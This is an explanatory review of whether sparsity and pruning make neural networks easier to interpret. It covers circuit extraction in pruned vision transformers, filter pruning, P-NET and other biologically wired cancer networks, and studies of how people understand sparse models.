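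To compare decisions, Zhang extracted circuits for 100 of the 1,000 classes. Each circuit had to reproduce the network's yes-or-no decision about one class, such as whether an image shows an alligator, with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Zhang selected each circuit from the network's 74,160 nodes by training a mask over them, as Gao and colleagues did.

Zhang changed that search to avoid problems like the ones Drori had found. The circuits had to match the network's own decisions rather than the correct labels. When Zhang used labels instead, the search could find circuits for an absurd rule that assigned images of one class to another, and these circuits followed the rule on 93% of new images.

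The search also keeps the divisor in each layer normalization step at or above its value in the full network, which limits how much the step can amplify its input. Zhang first tried fixing the divisor at its original value, but some calculations then overflowed and nine circuits shrank to nothing.

Finally, the circuits had to be equally faithful, since a circuit that reproduces fewer of the network's decisions can be smaller. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this. If a network answers "alligator" for 10 of 100 images, a circuit that never answers "alligator" agrees with it 90% of the time. Zhang therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

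κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is also 90%, so the useless circuit gets a κ of 0. For each class, Zhang found the network whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other networks' circuits to that level. The dense network's alligator circuit started with a κ of 0.72 and 16.7% of the nodes. The lowest κ for that class was 0.68, which the dense network could reach with 15.8% of the nodes.

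### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Zhang measured modularity in each of the network's MLP blocks as the gap between the normalized cut of the real weights and that of shuffled copies. A larger gap means more modularity. The last column of the table gives the number of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a network's class circuits, as a share of the average circuit.

| Network | Modularity gap | Circuit size (share of nodes) | Shared by nearly all classes |
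|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.55 | 15.6% | 18.1% |
| 70% pruned, finetuned | 0.54 | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 1.03 | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| 90% pruned, finetuned | 1.03 | 15.8% | 19.7% |

Finetuning without pruning left the modularity gap at 0.27, so the increase comes from pruning. The increase is smaller than it sounds. Zhang divided each block into 12 modules, so a gap of 1.03 means the average share of connection strength leaving a module is about 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies, compared with 2 points lower in the dense network. Most of the increase at 70% pruning comes from which weights were deleted. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the deleted weights in the same positions, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

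The circuits were larger in the pruned networks, with roughly 400 to 600 more nodes than the dense network's average of about 11,000. Finetuning seems to account for part of this growth. In a separate comparison, finetuning the dense network without pruning raised the share of nodes needed by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning it as well added another 0.58. The circuits for different classes also didn't become more separate, and at 90% sparsity they overlapped slightly more.

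Counting weights instead of nodes gives a much more flattering result, with about 3 times fewer weights per circuit at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. But this is just what deleting weights everywhere would produce. In the dense network, a circuit contains 22.8% of all weights. At 90% sparsity, it contains 24.9% of the tenth that survives, or 2.5% of the original number:

22.8 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 9

The circuit's share of the available weights has gone up slightly. The same caution applies to Gao and colleagues' 16-fold difference, which is also based on counts of connections.

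It is debatable whether a network with fewer weights but the same number of nodes would be easier to understand. A node with 30 inputs is easier to examine than one with 300, but a reader would still have to work out what each of the 11,000 nodes contributes, and nobody can keep that many in mind.

### How much depends on the extraction

Ablation may make the pruned networks' circuits look larger than they are. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average values, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned ones kept about half, and the 90%-pruned ones kept almost none. A network that is more sensitive to ablation might need extra nodes in its circuit just to compensate for the averaged nodes outside it.

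Zhang checked this on 20 classes by replacing the ablated nodes with their values on other images. The distilled 70%-pruned network's circuits were still 1.1 percentage points larger than the dense network's, but the distilled 90%-pruned network's circuits no longer clearly differed in size from the dense network's. The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

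Other settings could also change the comparison. Without the limit on layer normalization, the pruned networks' circuits looked smaller than the dense network's, by 0.2 points at 70% sparsity and 2.3 points at 90%, though neither difference was statistically clear. When the search processed all images of the class before any others, the distilled 90%-pruned network's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense network's, compared with 1.5 points when the images were shuffled. Doubling the penalty on circuit size cut the dense network's circuits from 15.1% of the nodes to 7.5%, but also lowered κ. The 15% figure therefore has little meaning except in comparison with circuits found under the same settings.

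The search also doesn't determine exactly which nodes belong to a circuit. Two searches on the same network produced circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes found by either search were found by both. For two circuits of 100 nodes each, that would mean about 79 shared nodes. Someone who named all the nodes in one circuit would be explaining many that another search leaves out.

### Testing circuits by repairing the network

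Since the result depends so much on the search, Zhang tested whether the circuits contain what each class depends on. Zhang pruned 70% of the dense network's weights at once, without recovery training, then restored some of the deleted weights and measured how much of the damage this undid.

Damage here means the drop in the average log probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If pruning lowers this average from −0.2 to −1.2 and restoring weights raises it to −0.4, the restoration undoes 80% of the damage (0.8 of the 1.0 drop).

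Zhang repeated this for each of the 100 classes and restored the same number of weights from different places:

- Weights whose input and output nodes both belong to the class's own circuit in the dense network undid 93% of the damage.
- Weights from the circuits of other classes, or from random sets of nodes, undid at most 42%.
- Weights from outside the circuit that came from the same layers and had similar pruning scores also undid at most 42%. In a stricter version with exactly equal numbers in every layer and score range, they undid 8%, and the class's own circuit undid 94%.

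For alligators, pruning lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Restoring a class's own circuit also worked better than restoring weights that Zhang chose by their estimated importance for the class. The best of those selections undid 65% of the accuracy loss. With magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, restoring the class's own circuit undid 81% of the loss, so the result doesn't depend on one pruning method.

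This is good evidence against one of Drori's worries, that a circuit may work only because the search has removed everything else. The rest of the pruned network keeps running during the restoration test, so we would not expect a circuit that worked only in isolation to repair its own class so much better than other classes' circuits do.

But the test identifies the weights that a class depends on without explaining what they compute. The repair used about 3 million weights on average, or 3.6% of those in the network's blocks, which is far too many to read. Zhang ran this test only on circuits from the dense network. The comparison also relies on the sizes of circuits from the pruned networks, and there is less evidence that those circuits contain the weights their classes depend on.

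### What Zhang's result means for modular pruning

Zhang's two networks are closely related, and both were trained on ImageNet. Zhang compared many classes but didn't repeat the pruning and recovery with different random seeds, so the uncertainty estimates leave out variation between training runs. The result may not hold for convolutional networks or for small classifiers of medical data, which have relatively few input features.

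The pruning methods weren't designed to produce modules either. They score weights by size or by size times input, and don't reward keeping the parts of a decision together. CRESPR is designed to produce modules, but Zhang didn't test it. The modules Zhang measured also lie within single MLP blocks and don't run from groups of pixels to the logits.

In Zhang's study, the weights became more modular but the decisions didn't become simpler, so a higher modularity score isn't enough to support CRESPR's claim. The study doesn't rule out that modular pruning can simplify a decision, but developers would have to show that their modules make the circuits smaller or more separate than those of a dense network given the same recovery training.

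Zhang suspects that training can organize a computation around sparse weights, while pruning removes weights from a computation that already exists. This would fit the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found. Nobody has tested the idea by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

### Removing whole filters

Deleting individual weights leaves all the units in place, so it may be the wrong kind of pruning for making a network easier to interpret. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, instead removed whole filters, the small sets of weights that a convolutional network applies across the image to produce one channel each. Their method deletes the filter whose removal lowers accuracy least, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats.

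Researchers removed 103 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer, and accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. They had sorted the filters by eye into 20 groups with similar patterns, such as diagonals or curves. The pruning tended to keep at least one filter from each group, so someone inspecting the network would have 40% fewer filters to look at and would still see most kinds of pattern. The researchers concluded that the pruned network is easier to interpret.

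This doesn't contradict Zhang, who left all the nodes in place. If two filters do the same job, removing one simplifies the network, while deleting scattered weights from both doesn't. So filter pruning is probably the more promising way to simplify a trained network.

The evidence for it is still thin. Abbasi-Asl and Yu grouped the filters by hand and didn't test whether anyone understood the smaller network better, or whether its decisions took fewer steps. They also pruned one layer at a time. The abstract speaks of "an order of magnitude fewer filters", but at 54% accuracy their AlexNet layers kept between 56% and 85% of their filters. (The tenfold savings in the paper are in memory, after further compression of the weights.)

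Of the first 20 filters the method removed from the first layer, 15 responded to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu take this as a sign that shape matters more for recognizing objects. That may be true of AlexNet, but a network that has lost many of its colour filters will probably rely more on shape than the original did. Someone who studies only the pruned network could therefore overestimate how much the original relies on shape.

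### A pruned network is a different classifier

The same difficulty affects any attempt to explain a network by pruning it first. An explanation of the pruned network's answer applies to the original only if both networks gave the same answer and reached it in the same way.

Zhang measured how often the networks agree. In the table, divergence is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two networks' probabilities match for every class and grows as their probabilities differ more.

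| Network | Same answer as the dense original | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, finetuned | 90.0% | 0.75 |
| 70% pruned, finetuned | 87.8% | 0.72 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 90.7% | 0.15 |
| 90% pruned, finetuned | 65.1% | 1.46 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 67.0% | 1.03 |

The 70%-pruned, finetuned network is about 3 percentage points less accurate than the original, but it classifies 12% of images differently. Most of this disagreement isn't specific to pruning, since finetuning the dense network changes its classification of 10% of images. At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks disagree with the original on about a third of images, so they are poor evidence of how it classifies images.

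### Where the disagreements fall

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that pruning doesn't affect all classes and images equally. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity to separate the effects of pruning from random variation between training runs. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the dense networks.

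| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes with an unusual change (of 1,000) | Images with a different most common answer (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – |
| Weights stored with 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Storing the weights with 16 bits hardly changes a network, so the 16-bit row gives a rough estimate of the noise. At a significance level of 5%, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show an unusual change by chance alone. Up to 50% sparsity, the number of images with a different answer stays close to the noise. At 90% sparsity, the changes were clearly larger than the noise. Accuracy fell by only 4 points, but nearly two thirds of the classes changed by an unusual amount and about 10% of the images got a different answer. The losses were concentrated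 in a minority of classes, and the gains in other classes were smaller.

The images whose answers changed after pruning were mostly hard. The dense networks classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a study with 85 people, 44% of these images required distinguishing between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. The pruned network is therefore least reliable as a substitute for the dense one in close cases, which are often the ones people want explained, such as a classifier's decision to admit a borderline patient.

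Zhang also found that pruning harmed some classes more than others. At 90% sparsity, the two pruning methods harmed largely the same classes, and classes with larger circuits in the dense network tended to lose more accuracy. At 70% sparsity, finetuning alone changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as pruning did.

Some of the damage also comes from how developers prune, so they can avoid it. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied small classifiers that sort internet traffic into 34 types using 39 measurements, a task closer to the hospital example than classifying photographs is. The main classifier was a convolutional network whose first layer had only 192 weights. Deleting 80% of the weights in every layer left 38 of these, and 46% of the first layer's filters lost all their inputs. Accuracy fell by 16 points, and 17 of the 34 classes suffered serious damage.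 The average F1 score per class, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, halved from 0.542 to 0.271.

Leaving the first layer unpruned prevented nearly all of this, with a loss of only 0.013. Developers who want feature subgroups can't copy this solution, because they need to remove most of the first-layer weights so that each module receives only some of the features.

A second repair left the weights unchanged. The network's normalization layers subtract a stored average from each channel's values, and some of these averages were badly wrong after pruning and finetuning. Recalculating the stored statistics from unlabelled training data brought the score back to about 0.50. A drawing of the weight graph would look the same before and after this repair, although the network classified far better afterwards.

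### Same answer, different reasons

A pruned network may give the same answers as the original for different reasons. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, tested this by fitting a simple classifier to a network's internal values, with human concepts as its inputs, and listing the concepts that got the most weight. For malignant skin lesions, the top three concepts in the original network were all clinically relevant signs. With 23% of the weights left, the list included a typical pigment network, which has no clinical connection with malignancy and had ranked first for benign lesions in the original.

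Their bird classifier's accuracy had dropped from 84.8% to 48% when about 28% of the weights were left, so the different concepts may be part of a general breakdown. Such a change would be alarming in a network that still worked well. Related concepts can also swap places in such a ranking for minor reasons. The top three concepts for malignant lesions had already changed after the first round of pruning, which removed only 10% of the weights.

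Frankle and Bau's network provides a better test because it lost little accuracy after pruning removed 89% of its weights. Nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. A little over half of the originally interpretable units therefore kept their label. A list of labels from the pruned network would be a poor description of the original, even though the two are almost equally accurate.

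### Distillation as a partial answer

Distillation seems the natural remedy, because it trains the pruned network to imitate the original. In Zhang's table, it reduced the divergence at 70% sparsity from 0.72 to 0.15. Part of this reduction occurred because finetuning on labels made the networks more confident than the original, while distillation didn't. The share of identical answers rose less, from 87.8% to 90.7%. At 90% sparsity, distillation helped very little.

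Even perfect imitation covers only the inputs used for it. Suppose a developer deletes the connection from blood pressure to unit A in the small hospital network and distils the original into what is left. If pulse is below blood pressure for every patient in the training data, the result could be

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 50)

B = max(0, 0.8x₃ − x₄ + 50)

"admit" logit = 2A − B − 50

The new network gives exactly the same logit as the original for all of these patients. Its modules are now completely separate, and the drawing describes it correctly.

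Then a patient arrives with a normal temperature and white cell count, a blood pressure of 80 and a pulse of 90. In the original network, A is 8 and B is 0, so the logit is 16, below the test plan's threshold of 17, and the hospital sends the patient home. In the distilled network, A is 50 and B is 24, so the logit is 26 and the hospital would admit the patient. The distilled network may well be right, because a pulse above the blood pressure can be a sign of shock. But its drawing can't show why the original network gave a logit below the threshold.

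A hospital could avoid the problem by using the pruned network for its actual decisions, but it would have to accept the loss of accuracy and check each class and the borderline patients separately. If the hospital keeps the original network, developers should make the same changes to a patient's measurements in both networks and compare the effects on the logits. They should include patients unlike those in the training data.

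## Repeated training: networks wired from gene groups to a diagnosis

To test whether an explanation still holds after a second training run, researchers have to match the parts of one network with the parts of another. Modules found by pruning are hard to match because they have no names. Cancer researchers can match units more easily because they decide before training which genes belong together and name every unit after a gene or a biological process. They then trace how the named units lead to a diagnosis, hoping to learn something about the disease.

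Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on such networks. An early one, DCell, predicted the growth of yeast from its genes. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* says DCell is widely regarded as foundational. Researchers have studied P-NET, a later network for prostate cancer, closely enough to show how far its explanations can be trusted.

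### From genes to a diagnosis

Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained and tested P-NET on 1,013 tumours. Of these, 680 were primary and 333 were metastatic cancers that had become resistant to hormone treatment. The network uses a tumour's genetic changes to predict which of the two types it is.

Its wiring comes from Reactome, a public database of pathways, which are sets of molecules that work together in a cell:

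1. Each gene has one unit with three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, present in many extra copies, or deleted.
2. A gene's unit connects only to the pathways that Reactome assigns the gene to.
3. Each pathway connects only to the broader processes that contain it. There are five layers of these pathways and processes.
4. After every hidden layer, an extra output predicts the diagnosis from that layer alone. The final answer is the average of these predictions.

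To enforce the wiring, Elmarakeby and colleagues multiply each weight matrix W, entry by entry, by a mask M that is 1 where Reactome lists a relationship and 0 everywhere else. A layer with inputs x and biases b then computes

y = tanh((M ∗ W)ᵀx + b)

where tanh squeezes each total into the range from −1 to 1. The forbidden weights have no effect at any point in training, so the path claim from the theory section holds by design. But the extra outputs also let a gene affect the diagnosis without passing through any pathway, so a drawing that runs only from genes through pathways to the diagnosis leaves out some of the routes.

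P-NET has about 71,000 weights. Elmarakeby and colleagues calculated that a dense network with the same units would have more than 270 million. They didn't train one that large, but P-NET did better than a dense network with 14 million parameters. It also did better on average than a dense network with as many parameters as P-NET, although the difference was statistically significant only with training sets of up to 500 tumours.

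P-NET classified 83% of the test tumours correctly, compared with about 67% for calling every tumour primary. Its AUC was 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen metastatic tumour scores higher than a randomly chosen primary one 93% of the time. On tumours from two other studies, it correctly classified 73% of the primary cancers and 80% of the metastatic ones.

### How the flow diagram is made

The wiring doesn't show which pathways matter, so Elmarakeby and colleagues gave every unit an importance score using a method called DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the units of a layer. For example, if the output is 0.3 for the reference and 0.8 for the patient, three units might get shares of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to the difference of 0.5.

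They then added up each unit's shares over all the test patients and took the absolute value of the total. A unit that adds 0.2 for half the patients and subtracts 0.2 for the other half therefore scores 0, even though it affects every patient. The scores rank units by their net effect across the group, so explaining one patient's diagnosis would require that patient's own shares.

The results appear in a Sankey diagram, a flow chart whose bands run from the types of genetic change through the highest-scoring genes and pathways to the outcome. It shows, for instance, that the gene AR matters mainly because of extra copies, TP53 because of mutations and PTEN because of deletions. All three were already known to drive prostate cancer.

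### The gene that went to the laboratory

A less expected gene, MDM4, also scored highly. Its protein can block TP53, which normally suppresses tumours. Elmarakeby and colleagues followed this up in several ways:

- In an earlier experiment that had overactivated more than 17,000 gene sequences in prostate cancer cells, extra MDM4 was associated with resistance to the drug enzalutamide.
- When the researchers disabled MDM4 in four types of prostate cancer cell, the number of living cells fell by about 50 to 80% compared with controls.
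- A drug that inhibits MDM4 and a related protein worked better on cells with an intact TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one.

This is good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer cells, and a later review, *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, presents it as a potential drug target revealed by P-NET. But the experiments tested only the gene, and P-NET could have identified the right gene while processing it quite differently from the way the diagram shows.

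It isn't clear that finding MDM4 required a network either. Resistant tumours more often had many extra copies of MDM4, with a chi-squared statistic of 40.8. A difference that large would stand out even if someone tested every gene in the network separately, so simple counting would probably have identified MDM4 as a candidate too, though perhaps as part of a much longer list.

### Fifty more networks

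The published scores came from a single training run. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) trained P-NET another 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seeds, which set the starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the published one, so there was no reason to prefer the published network's explanation.

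Many units got similar scores each time, but a considerable number didn't. In each of the two layers with the broadest processes, the unit that ranked first in the published network fell only to second in the retrained ones. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also retrained DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. The correlation between two networks' scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. At −0.98, the higher a unit scored in one network, the lower it generally scored in the other.

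These networks all had the same wiring, so training could change only how they used their paths. Pruning a classifier again from new starting weights can change the paths themselves, so its explanations may vary more than P-NET's, although the small number of modules could also make them steadier.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the variation to the data having several informative inputs that a network can use. They recommend averaging the scores over many training runs, which gives a better idea of what the data support. But the average may not describe any of the individual networks. Suppose two pathways carry the same information, and half the networks rely entirely on one while the rest rely entirely on the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, both pathways then average 0.5, which wrongly suggests that each network uses both. A hospital that uses one of these networks still needs an explanation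 of that network.

Selby and colleagues describe another remedy, dropout on the hidden units, which keeps the network from depending on an arbitrary choice between redundant ones.

### Importance that comes from the wiring

Repeating the training doesn't reveal a bias that affects every run. Some pathways contain far more genes than others, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny suspected that the units representing these larger pathways would score highly whatever the data, because they have more connections.

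They tested this by making all the genes equally informative. In the artificial data, every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every metastatic tumour, and no gene was altered in any primary one. Any difference in importance between units then had to come from the wiring. Some units still scored much higher than others, and the same ones did so in run after run.

Suppose, for example, that one pathway has 50 genes and another has 2, each altered gene's unit has the value 1, and every weight is 0.01. In a metastatic tumour where all these genes are altered, the pathways' totals are 0.5 and 0.02. The larger pathway has a much stronger signal to pass on, although all the genes are equally informative.

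The top units scored far higher with the real data than with the artificial data, so their importance wasn't only a product of the wiring. Many lower-ranked units scored just as high or higher with the artificial data.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained networks on the real genetic data with randomly assigned diagnoses. These networks did no better than guessing on new patients. Yet their importance scores were about as large as those of networks trained on the real diagnoses, were reproducible between runs, and had a correlation of 0.48 with the real scores. A diagram drawn from one of these networks could therefore look quite like the real one, even though the network had learned nothing about cancer.

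Elmarakeby and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They divided a unit's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. But Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that direct connections weren't the main source of the bias. A unit's score was more closely related to its reachability, the number of units with a path of any length to that unit.

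The same bias could affect a pruned medical classifier. A module with 30 measurements may look more important than one with 3 simply because it receives more information. Training the classifier on shuffled diagnoses, with its wiring fixed, would show how much of the module's score comes from its size.

### Subtracting the bias

Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected the scores by putting the real and shuffled-label scores on a common scale, averaging them over the training runs and subtracting the shuffled score from the real one. AR's score stayed high and MDM4's stayed positive, but TP53's became negative.

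A negative score for TP53 means that its unit scored lower on the real diagnoses than expected from its position. It doesn't show that TP53 is unimportant in prostate cancer, or even that P-NET ignores it. Quantile normalization, the scaling method, gives both sets of scores the same distribution, so the differences average out to zero and some must be negative. The subtraction also assumes that the wiring adds the same amount of importance whether or not the network has learned something, which may not be true.

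As a check, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer from another dataset. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each disease. That is plausible, but subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, which would also lower the correlations. A better test would be whether the corrected scores for prostate cancer agree between two separate groups of patients.

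### Does biological wiring beat random wiring?

If the Reactome pathways help P-NET recognize metastatic cancer, P-NET should do better than an equally sparse network with shuffled connections. Sparsity alone may help by keeping a network from memorizing a small set of patients.

In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) reproduced P-NET's results and then trained 30 networks with the real connections and 30 with shuffled ones. The shuffled networks performed significantly worse on the test patients, and Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the biological information is important for P-NET's accuracy.

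Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, came to the opposite conclusion in a study of 15 biologically wired models. They trained each model and its randomized version 20 times, dividing the patients into training and test sets differently each time. None of the 15 did significantly better with biological wiring, and three did significantly better with random wiring. These were P-NET's results:

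| Wiring of P-NET | Average AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| From Reactome | 0.899 | 0.021 |
| Random links from genes to pathways | 0.896 | 0.024 |
| Random links between pathways | 0.887 | 0.025 |
| Both random | 0.892 | 0.027 |

Differences in experimental design may explain the disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues tested all their networks on the same 102 patients, so their result could depend partly on who those patients were. Caranzano and colleagues varied the patients, which makes their result more general but could hide a small advantage. All three random versions of P-NET did score slightly lower than the original.

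The method of shuffling also matters. Caranzano and colleagues left the number of genes in each pathway unchanged. Pedersen and colleagues report keeping the total number of connections, but if their shuffling also evened out the sizes of the pathways, it removed those size differences along with the biological information. The two studies also used different measures of accuracy.

*HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* describes a biologically wired network that predicts scores on four cognitive tests. The apparent benefit of the wiring depended on the error measure. Shuffling the connections increased squared error on most of the tests, but some of the altered networks had slightly lower absolute error than the original on three of the four. Squared error gives more weight to large mistakes, so the biological wiring may mainly have prevented a few bad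 predictions.

Overall, biological wiring seems to offer at most a small gain in accuracy over equally sparse random wiring. Selby and colleagues give more weight to the positive results, including those of Pedersen and colleagues, but they also report that many papers include no comparison with a network that lacks biological wiring.

There is less evidence about explanations. Caranzano and colleagues compared the input features ranked as important in four of the models under biological and random wiring. In DeepKEGG, which predicts whether cancer will return, 21 of the top 100 features with biological wiring were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 with random wiring. In two other models, the rankings from the two kinds of wiring had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56. These correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how well the rankings from two training runs with the same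 wiring agree, since that agreement could also be low.

Neither Pedersen and colleagues nor Caranzano and colleagues measured whether biological wiring makes explanations more stable from run to run. Greater stability wouldn't prove the explanations right, because P-NET's scores were reproducible even with shuffled diagnoses. Predictions can also be reliably wrong. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with another type of network that used different biological information and was almost as accurate overall. For 50 of the 102 test patients, the two types gave probabilities of metastatic cancer that differed by at least 10%, and some patients were consistently misclassified by one type but not the other, whatever the starting weights.

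### What a unit's name is worth

In Caranzano and colleagues' randomized models, a unit named after a pathway takes its input from arbitrary genes. These models still predict about as well, and anyone could draw them with the same labels. The labels come from the designer, so they need the same testing as the names people give to the modules of a pruned network.

Training P-NET only compares the network's predictions with the diagnoses, so nothing in it makes the unit called "cell cycle" measure the activity of the cell cycle. The extra outputs may even make the names less accurate, because they train every layer to predict the diagnosis itself. Elmarakeby and colleagues found that many high-ranking units have different values in primary and metastatic tumours, but useful units in a classifier would differ in this way whatever they were called.

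The sign of a unit's value has no fixed meaning either. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), every prediction stays the same if the signs of a unit's bias and of all the weights into and out of it are reversed. A high value of the "cell cycle" unit could therefore mean more activity in one training run and less in the next.

Caranzano and colleagues suggest that units in such networks may combine several unrelated signals. According to Selby and colleagues, no study has conclusively shown that the units' values reflect both the data and the biology built into the wiring. DeepKEGG found nearly as many well-known cancer genes with random wiring, so finding such genes at the top of the diagram isn't enough to show this. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* also warns that researchers often present confirmation of known relationships as evidence that a model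 is plausible, although even untrained networks can produce meaningful-looking explanations.

A more direct test would compare a unit with a separate measurement of the process it is named after. Elmarakeby and colleagues had RNA data, which show how active each gene is, for 659 tumours. These data could show whether the "cell cycle" unit tracks the activity of cell-cycle genes, and whether it does so better than the same unit in a randomly wired network. The most informative cases would be primary tumours with a very active cell cycle, because a unit that measures the cell cycle should respond differently to them than one that predicts metastasis.

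## Studies with people: do sparse models help anyone understand?

Even if P-NET's "cell cycle" unit did measure the cell cycle, a doctor who saw the diagram might not understand the network any better. Calling a network interpretable means claiming that people can understand it, so researchers eventually have to test that claim with people.

A study with people can measure whether they like an explanation, whether they can predict the model's output, or whether they notice when the model is wrong. In the largest set of experiments, a good result on one of these measures did not imply a good result on the others.

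The three most relevant studies concern a network with a sparse last layer, a price formula with few features, and a network that chooses among groups of features named by people. None of these models had sparse weights all the way from the inputs to the decision, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about CRESPR's claim.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced only the last layer of each network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the earlier layers turn an image into 2,048 values, called deep features. The last layer computes a score for each of 1,000 classes, using one weight for each pair of feature and class, about 2 million in total. Wong and colleagues fitted the new last layer with a mix of L1 and L2 penalties that drove most weights to exactly zero. The new layer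 used only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

A short list of features also described the sparse layer much better than the dense one. Using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, the sparse layer still reached 69.8%, and without them it fell to 10.8%. The dense layer reached 58.5% with its top ten and 55.2% without them. The top ten features of a dense layer therefore show a reader only a small part of what it uses.

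To test whether a sparse layer helped people understand a model, Wong and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. The workers saw five features that the layer used for a class, each as a picture designed to activate it, along with the weights, but they weren't told what the class was. They then chose which of three photographs matched the features best. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Over 1,000 tasks, the workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

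This is a large effect, and the workers couldn't get it from knowing the class name. But the two groups didn't see equally complete explanations, because five features are around a fifth of what the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny fraction of what the dense layer uses. That difference is partly an advantage of the sparse layer, since nobody will look at 2,048 pictures. The study still leaves open how people would do with a better summary of the dense layer.

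The workers also learned about only one step of the classification. A picture of a feather-like texture may show them what counts towards the class "quill", but not how the earlier dense layers detect that texture. The result therefore doesn't apply to modules that run through a whole network.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) used a much simpler model. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The formula had either two features or eight, and some participants could see it while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and both formulas gave the same rounded price for ordinary apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the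 model.

The two-feature formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. People who could see it were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula and had to go by earlier examples. Eight numbers is far fewer than the number of lines in most drawings of pruned networks.

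### Noticing when the model is wrong

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the formula's inflated price than people who couldn't.

The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Here too, people who could see the formula made larger errors in estimating the actual price, and participants who had a model did worse on average than those who had none.

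The later experiments help to explain this:

- The second experiment used prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same.
- In the third, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Being able to see the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.
- In the fourth, some participants read a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, those who saw the formula again did worse. With it, there was no significant difference.

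Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload: people who study the formula look less closely at the apartment. But "overload" is a slightly odd term for the effect of two coefficients. They also considered that people who simulate the model well may anchor on their own guess, which will be too high when the model's price is too high. Anchoring can't be the full explanation, because nobody in the fourth experiment had to guess the model's output. A visible formula may also give people a reason to accept the price, since they can check that the sum is right and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense.

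Seeing the two-feature formula didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments either, although they would have done better if they had. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in this model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the hidden eight-feature model, but this difference didn't reappear in the second experiment.

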